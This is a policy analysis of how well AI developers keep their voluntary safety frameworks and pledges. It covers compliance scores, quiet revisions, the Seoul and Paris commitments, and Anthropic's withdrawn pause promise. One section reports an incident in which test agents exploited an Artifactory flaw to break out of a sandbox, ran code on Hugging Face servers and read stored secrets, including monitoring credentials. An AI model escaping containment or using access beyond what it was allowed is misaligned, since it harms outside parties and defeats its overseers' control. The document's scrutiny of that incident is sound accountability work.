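Wang and colleagues counted a promise as unfulfilled whenever they found no public evidence that the company had kept it, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. They argue that the companies made these promises publicly, partly to earn trust, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. However, only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a detailed account of a security system could help a thief. Still, at least one company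 met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

The rule is probably too harsh as a measure of compliance, but it makes more sense as a measure of how much reason the public has to trust the companies, since outsiders cannot tell an unreported safeguard from a missing one. In that sense, the 17% is the share of the security promises that the public could have confirmed.

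### What the frameworks commit companies to

The White House text was three pages long and had to suit 16 different companies. A framework that a company writes for itself could be much more specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how specific 12 of them were. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. (It also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.)

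The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. The researchers took the documents at face value, so a company could score well without following its own framework.

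Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four dimensions. The researchers found that vague wording often made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept a promise.

Two companies' commitments on when to reassess a model's risks differ in how easily they can be checked. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to evaluating its systems every three months or when performance increases sixfold. Anyone who knew the dates of Naver's tests could tell whether it had kept to the schedule. Google DeepMind's framework states that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It is hard to see how Google DeepMind could break this commitment, even by never updating a safety case, because "may" allows it to do nothing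 and the company itself judges what is necessary.

A promise can be checkable but weak. Naver's framework scored only 10% overall, and its schedule helps outsiders only if the company publishes the dates.

Commitments to stop are also loose. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta's commitment to stop applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so the obligation could end if a rival releases a similar model. Few frameworks give an independent person the job of objecting. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and all 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

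Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the frameworks are vague partly because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models. They conclude that today's frameworks may do more to help companies develop their own methods than to help outsiders hold the companies to account.

### Have later versions become more precise?

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both frameworks became less exact in several places. This suggests that uncertainty is not the main cause of vague wording, because if it were, frameworks should become more exact as companies gain experience.

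xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In the August version, the first commitment had gone and the second had become "may notify". Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The older version also named three internal councils responsible for oversight, which the newer one replaces with an "appropriate governance function".

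A company may have good reasons to drop a number, such as finding that it was the wrong one, but readers can judge those reasons only if they know what changed and why. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' own changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. The companies failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict standard, and 30% on a lenient standard that accepted a mention of the general class of commitment. For the 34% that met only the lenient standard, a reader might have learned, for example, that the company had revised its security commitments, but not which one or how.

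If a company that signed the Seoul pledge revises its framework without saying so, it is arguably breaking its promise to explain changes.

Some companies do explain themselves. Anthropic, for example, published its reasoning at length when it withdrew its promise to pause. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found that frameworks had become fuller, noting new or updated texts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. They added that the texts sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority for decisions, so there is little sign that the newer frameworks are easier to check.

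### A young field, or strict graders?

Companies can fairly object that Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their methods over decades. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Their data offer a partial test of this defence. They combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. The median company scored 18%, which is 82 points short of full marks. The youth of the field could explain 46 of those points (100 − 54), because they go beyond what any company has put in writing. The other 36 (54 − 18) represent commitments that some other company has already made.

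The split is rough because choosing the highest of 12 scores on every criterion also selects the graders' most generous judgements, and what suits one company may not suit another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score also came from a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them.

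The defence is stronger for risk analysis than for governance. Risk analysis requires a company to state how much risk it accepts and how it will measure that risk. The combined best score there is only 39%, so nobody seems to have worked out how to do it well. In governance, the combined best score is 75%, but the median is 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company could appoint them without any new science.

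Wang and colleagues graded leniently in several ways. They awarded a point for meeting a minimum standard even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Companies that make no images or audio received full marks on the questions about labelling AI-generated images and audio. Anthropic gained four of its 24 points this way, and would have scored 77% (20 out of 26) instead of 80% without those questions.

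Strict marking also lowers everyone's score, so it cannot easily explain the differences between companies. Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Wang and colleagues: pledge indicators met | Stelling and colleagues: framework score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
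| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two studies rank the companies in a similar order, even though one scored evidence of action and the other scored written promises. This suggests that the scores reflect a real difference between the companies. That difference might be how much care they take over safety, or only how much they publish, since detailed documents earn higher scores in both studies.

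The same companies lead the latest scorecard. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the Future of Life Institute's summary lists grades from B− to F. Rankings below the top three are less stable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

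The institute is a campaigning group and designs the index itself, although an independent panel evaluates the companies. Disclosure has improved in one respect, as five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the previous edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

### Missed deadlines and missing reports

Some promises are easy to check without a scoring system. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that missed the Seoul pledge's February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework and still had not published one at the time of the study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The deadline was one of the pledge's clearest terms, and missing it carried no penalty.

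xAI did publish a framework, in which it committed to sharing the results of its evaluations. Stelling and colleagues report that it then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually present such results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber abilities that xAI had set in its draft framework. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. A draft is not a binding promise, and xAI may have had technical reasons for removing the numbers. The effect, though, was that an outsider could no longer use them to argue that Grok 4 needed stronger safeguards.

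Outsiders noticed both cases because the missing documents were supposed to be public. Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. The best-documented example so far involves OpenAI, which ranked first or second in all three assessments above.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, certain safeguards were off so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

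AI agents running on these models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for storing software, and used it to reach the internet. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the tests it had set them, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

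In May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

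It is difficult to say whether OpenAI broke its own framework. Frameworks require companies to test models for dangerous abilities, and a test with every safeguard switched on would understate those abilities. The failure was in containing the test. Stelling and colleagues graded a version of OpenAI's framework and gave it 10% for defining how secure containment had to be, because it did not state what level would be sufficient, and without a stated level nobody can show that the company fell below it.

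The incident also showed that frameworks in general had neglected the risk of losing control of a model. They concentrate on what customers or thieves might do with one, and Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control had a median score of 6%. OpenAI's report states that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so the company evidently monitored its customers' use of its models more effectively than its own tests.

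Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard. The executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the emails, but its statement that no extra security measures followed relies on the employees' account.

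*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. Pusateri also said OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

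The executives' answer gives a rare direct view of the pressure that critics of voluntary commitments describe. Delay had an obvious downside while the danger was still hypothetical, and the company kept its release date despite having published a framework.

Five people told Reuters for *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI responded that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI高管会议室被安放窃听设备，前员工称此前已警告安全漏洞多年* (2026). The site also reports that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security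 infrastructure.

Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI 67% for weight security, well above the average, because it had published a description of its secure research environment and access controls. Such a description shows that a company has a policy, but not that the policy works. OpenAI lost control of a test, and Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

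By late September, OpenAI had responded to the incident by pausing training of its most advanced models and announcing that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Holding back a model in a close race is stronger evidence of commitment than any wording in a framework. But OpenAI did this after a public accident, with regulators and the press watching. Frameworks are supposed to make a company stop when its own test results warrant it, before anything has gone wrong, and this case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done that.

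Staff remain one of the few sources outsiders have for learning whether a company follows its policy, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that source less certain. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in October three former employees alleged the company had dismissed them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared it might go back on a recent safety commitment. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that it stood by the commitment.

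The public record does not settle who is right, but frameworks differ in the protection they promise to staff who raise concerns. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues graded commits the company to protecting people from retaliation if they report breaches, and to not using contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but includes no promise not to retaliate.

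## Have other developers followed the leaders?

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by March 2025, and METR listed the same twelve in December. All of them had signed the Seoul pledge. The practice spread quickly as a government deadline approached and seems to have stalled once it passed.

Every company listed with a published framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in March 2025, had also joined the Seoul pledge. Sixteen organisations signed the pledge in May 2024 and four joined later, according to METR. Of these twenty, twelve had published a framework and six had not. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance of AI, and Samsung, which had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

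### Who published, and when

The last column of this table shows how many of METR's nine common elements each framework contained in December 2025.

| Company | First framework | Nearby event | Elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | White House commitments, two months earlier | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Anthropic's policy and the British AI summit | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Seoul summit, a few days later | 9 |
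| Naver | Mid-2024 | Seoul pledge | 5 |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | Seoul pledge | 7 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Paris summit deadline | 9 |
| G42 | February 2025 | Paris summit deadline | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Paris summit deadline | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Paris summit deadline | 8 |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | Paris summit deadline | 6 |
| Cohere | Early 2025 | Paris summit deadline | 4 |
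| Nvidia | Early 2025 | Paris summit deadline | 5 |

Five companies published frameworks in the sixteen months to the end of 2024, seven in the first three months of 2025, and none in the next nine months. If the twelve had published at random times over these 28 months, an average of about 1.3 would have done so in any given three months (12 × 3/28).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more plausible examples of imitation, since both published their frameworks before signing the Seoul pledge. But governments were already promoting such policies, and Google DeepMind published so close to the Seoul summit that it probably knew what the pledge would contain. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, may be a clearer example because it was not among the sixteen original signatories, though it is unclear whether it had already decided to join when it wrote its policy.

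After March 2025, companies only revised existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists new versions from OpenAI in April, Anthropic in May, Meta in July, xAI in August and Google DeepMind in September. Anthropic has been the most active since then. METR's *Published company policies* shows that it went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4.

Twelve remains the best count for late 2026, but it is a minimum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine large developers on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, as they had a year earlier, and the reviewers told the other four to publish full frameworks. A smaller company could have published a framework without appearing in either source. Some developers now also have a legal duty to publish, so a newcomer's framework would be weaker evidence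 of a voluntary norm.

### The signatories that published nothing

The six companies that missed the Seoul deadline have made little visible progress. Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute urged Mistral AI to publish a full framework, which suggests Mistral had at most a partial one. Reviewers thought Mistral's leaders consistently downplayed the risks of frontier models. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute were not on METR's December 2025 list, and the 2026 index does not cover them.

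Some of these companies may have had little to write about. Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, two months before the company signed. Mistral was not a leading developer, but that is a weaker excuse, because neither were Naver and Cohere, and both published frameworks.

### What the later frameworks copied

METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, when it studied the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and based its list of common elements on what they shared. A count of nine elements is therefore almost guaranteed for those three companies. For companies that came later, the count roughly measures how closely they followed the leaders' template.

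| Element | Later frameworks that contain it (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 9 |
| Accountability | 9 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 |
| Timetable for testing | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 4 |

The later companies left out mostly the commitments that could be burdensome. Every company described safeguards, named someone responsible and reserved the right to change the document. Only five promised to halt development under some conditions, and only four committed to testing thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. A developer that tests lightly is less likely to find that its models cross its own thresholds, so a framework without a commitment to thorough testing may never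 require the developer to do anything burdensome.

The counts probably make the later frameworks look stronger than they are, because METR records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. The counts also predate Anthropic's 2026 revision, which dropped its original promise to pause.

Some companies copied the substance closely. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerned people with basic technical training. OpenAI's refers to "novice" actors with a basic relevant background, Microsoft's to someone with a science education, and G42's to someone with only introductory biology experience. OpenAI and Microsoft both set their highest threshold at a model that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". They probably did not arrive at that phrase independently, but they were close business partners and may have consulted the same biosecurity specialists.

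Coverage of other risks varies more. Eleven of the twelve frameworks address biological or chemical weapons in some form. Only six list the automation of AI research, which might lead a company to lose control of the pace of its own work. These six are the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. The versions of Meta's and G42's frameworks that METR compared covered only cyberattacks and weapons. Meta has since expanded its framework, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with provisions on loss of control.

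Cohere's framework is the least like Anthropic's. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting in it. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, whose lawyers are probably more concerned about discrimination than about pandemics, so its choice of risks may suit its customers. But the Seoul pledge was about severe risks, and Google DeepMind's framework covers those much more fully. It addresses weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misaligned models.

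### Chinese developers

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge had published a framework, and none of the twelve is Chinese. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the pledge but had not published one.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments that a Chinese industry alliance had drawn up. METR cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, of how closely these commitments mirror the Seoul ones. The resemblance suggests that Chinese companies adopted the language of the Seoul pledges more readily than the practice of publishing a framework.

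In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the nearest Chinese equivalent with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sets thresholds for severe risks and offers Chinese companies a local template, but it does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Z.ai and Alibaba still received a D− for safety frameworks, one step below xAI, which has a framework. The reviewers said the companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership.

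A developer that answers to the state before releasing a product has less reason to publish promises to the public, so it may have controls even if it has no published framework. The reviewers, however, criticised complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks. Both views could be right if officials check closely for some harms and leave others to the companies.

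Less is known about what the companies do in practice. The reviewers credited Alibaba with dividing safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the group's security team, and with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They found that Z.ai had some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and controlling models used inside the company. They noted no progress at DeepSeek. All three received an F for risk assessment, the part of the index that covers tests for dangerous abilities. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect missing information.

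Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has gone further in a personal capacity. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang among the first supporters of its campaign for governments to agree on international limits for AI. Tang may still see no advantage in Z.ai publishing limits for itself alone.

### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral all release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Openness changes what a framework can do, but it does not by itself explain why a company has no framework, because several companies that have one, including Meta and Nvidia, also release open-weight models.

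The usual safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights. Once the weights are published, users can run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

An open-weight developer therefore has to make its main safety decision before release, on the assumption that somebody will remove the safeguards. It can test how dangerous the model would then be by removing them itself. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version fell short of the "high" threshold in its framework. The test requires no control over the model after release, so DeepSeek or Mistral could adopt it too.

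Developers without frameworks can also weaken the promises of those that have them. For example, Meta's commitment to stop could lapse if a developer without a framework released a similarly dangerous model for anyone to download.

### Why did the practice spread?

Government pressure best explains the publication dates. Many frameworks came out just before the deadline and few came out afterwards, as expected if companies were working to meet it. If companies had simply been copying their rivals, frameworks should have appeared more gradually after each leader published, and some should have come from companies that had signed nothing.

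The deadline can explain when companies published their frameworks, but not why they agreed to it. Some may have signed in Seoul because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were signing and they didn't want to look careless. If so, they were already imitating those companies nine months before the frameworks appeared. The companies that signed were also probably the most willing to write a framework, so comparing them with DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign, would exaggerate the pledge's effect. The pressure to publish was evidently not enough for six of the signatories.

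Companies may also have been preparing for regulation. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before most of the frameworks appeared. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks within two months of the rules taking effect, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller versions of 2026 to approaching deadlines in Europe and the United States. Expected law seems a good explanation for the revisions. For the first versions, its influence is harder to separate from that of the Seoul pledge, because a company could have written one document with both in mind.

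The frameworks' similar wording probably comes from METR rather than directly from Anthropic. Anthropic drew on METR's earlier work for the first policy, and METR has since helped others write theirs. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a complete template in English, French and Chinese that anyone may reuse. METR based it mainly on a draft of the EU's code of practice and partly on its own comparison of existing frameworks. METR also offers to advise developers directly. A company that worked from the template would produce a framework resembling Anthropic's policy even if it had never looked at that policy.

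The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is another way for norms to spread. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum has published a brief on what a framework should contain. Those six companies' frameworks include an average of 8.8 of METR's nine elements, compared with 6 for the other six companies. Without the three whose policies METR studied first, the members still average 8.7.

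This is suggestive, but the Forum's members are also among the largest companies on the list and have plenty of staff to write long policies. G42 was not a member, but it had help from SaferAI, and its framework has all nine elements. Both patterns fit the idea that contact with specialists makes a framework more complete, whatever the company's reason for writing one.

The remaining explanations have less evidence behind them. Customers may have influenced Cohere's choice of risks, but nobody has documented a large customer demanding a framework as a condition of purchase. People who moved between companies, such as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic, could have spread the idea. That could help explain why the early policies are alike, but not why seven companies published theirs within three months.

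The most plausible account is that Anthropic and METR supplied a workable design, governments persuaded companies to promise frameworks by a fixed date, and approaching laws gave companies a reason to keep them up to date. In that account, the leaders' example mattered mostly because governments took it up. Internal records of when each company decided to write its framework, and for whom, would test this much better than publication dates.

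### The Paris Call

Governments and companies tried again on 9 November 2026, when ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Six countries also signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

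Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list and omits Sakana AI without giving a reason.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it*, reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from both lists. Only four of the twelve companies with frameworks signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other signatories include companies that had never published a framework, such as one that makes AI video presenters and one that makes image generators.

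Companies choose among pledges, too. Microsoft signed in Paris after staying out of a White House accord in September.

Under the text, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting tests by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. They must have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to improve how they share information about serious incidents.

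The Paris Call's addition of internal use is helpful because a model can cause harm before release, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face during testing. Both companies signed the Call. In other respects, it asks for less than the Seoul pledge did. Stanciuc notes that it has no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. It also sets no deadline for companies to publish anything, although the deadline seems to have been the most effective part of the Seoul pledge.

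The declaration is especially mild on open-weight models. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of openness. The duty to have a shutdown mechanism covers only operations the developer controls, which excludes copies that others have downloaded. Mistral and the other open-weight developers could sign without changing how they release models.

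Mistral's signature also gives some reason to doubt that publishing a framework has become a norm. Mistral had promised one in Seoul and missed the deadline, and reviewers were still asking for a full one in June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft still signed a new declaration alongside it. They may have objected privately, or decided it was better to have a reluctant company in the agreement than outside it. But if developers strongly disapproved of companies that fail to publish, the signing would have been an obvious time to show it.

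### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, required even less. They grew out of a September meeting at which King Charles III asked AI leaders to keep the technology under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then developed the text in confidential talks, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

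Constantin (2026) summarises the ten principles in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. Under them, AI should serve people and the environment, and should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest, caution at the frontier is common sense, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly. Other principles concern fulfilling work and access to education.

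Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Google, Nvidia and Amazon did not sign in Paris, and the lower demands here may be part of the reason they took part. The Ditchley Foundation does not name Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, but the "other major technology companies" it mentions could include some of them.

Some coverage made the companies' involvement sound firmer than it was. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) describes rules that the companies agreed, but also reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The foundation refers only to people who contributed. It wants the principles to build trust in AI and help people judge difficult choices, and did not intend them as regulation. Companies cannot formally join or withdraw from the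 principles, so helping to write them does not count as adopting a safety practice in the way that publishing a framework does.

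## Does the norm hold when restraint costs a company its lead?

Developers give up little by writing a framework, and even less by helping to draft general principles. But a company that keeps a promise to stop development may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrew it on 24 February 2026, without ever having had to pause.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

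In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safeguards, but the policy always included an exception based on rivals' actions. At first, according to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and work to persuade the US government to regulate.

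Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no general promise to pause. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

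The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. For such a model, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, use AI to monitor records of all its critical development work, and test the model's behavior systematically. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue strongly that even a leading state could not use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had previously presented some of its industry recommendations as its own commitments.

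Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades itself. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them simply because it cannot meet them. The first roadmap included launching "moonshot" research projects on security. Anthropic reported doing this by 2 April, less than six weeks later, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, so the later goals will be a better test.

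Risk Reports, the other main addition, cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if those models pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must acknowledge in them when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's procedures.

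The remaining part of the promise to delay is in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress in the way described above.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
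| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay development and release until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

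None of these commitments requires Anthropic to fall behind a less careful rival. Its duty to delay when it is ahead ends once it loses the lead, and waiting when its rivals are equally careful only brings it up to their standard. The written policy therefore implies fairly directly that restraint should not survive the loss of a lead.

Anthropic's update log lists three further revisions within about three months, none of which restored a duty to pause. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold for automated research refers to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2, on 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised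 the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and changed how the company reports on individual models between Risk Reports.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, it reviewed whether the policy had done what it hoped and concluded that it had worked well inside the company. Anthropic built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests because its rules required them, and it put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and with informing early AI laws.

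Anthropic had also expected that reaching a capability threshold would help persuade companies and governments to act together, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case to others. It had expected governments to become more active as AI grew more capable, but federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

The safeguards still to come also looked too hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. RAND describes that standard as "currently not possible" and says meeting it will likely require help from national security agencies.

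The successes therefore came while the safeguards were manageable, and Anthropic changed its commitments when it expected them to become much more burdensome. This makes the policy's early record a poor guide to how the company would behave under greater pressure.

The ambiguity of the thresholds also left Anthropic room to avoid declaring that a model had crossed one. As GovAI points out, the company had an incentive to avoid this, because under the old rules such a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It decided that the model could not, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic had published a report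 on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and nothing shows that the incentive affected its decision. But outsiders had no good way to check, and would have had the same difficulty at every later threshold.

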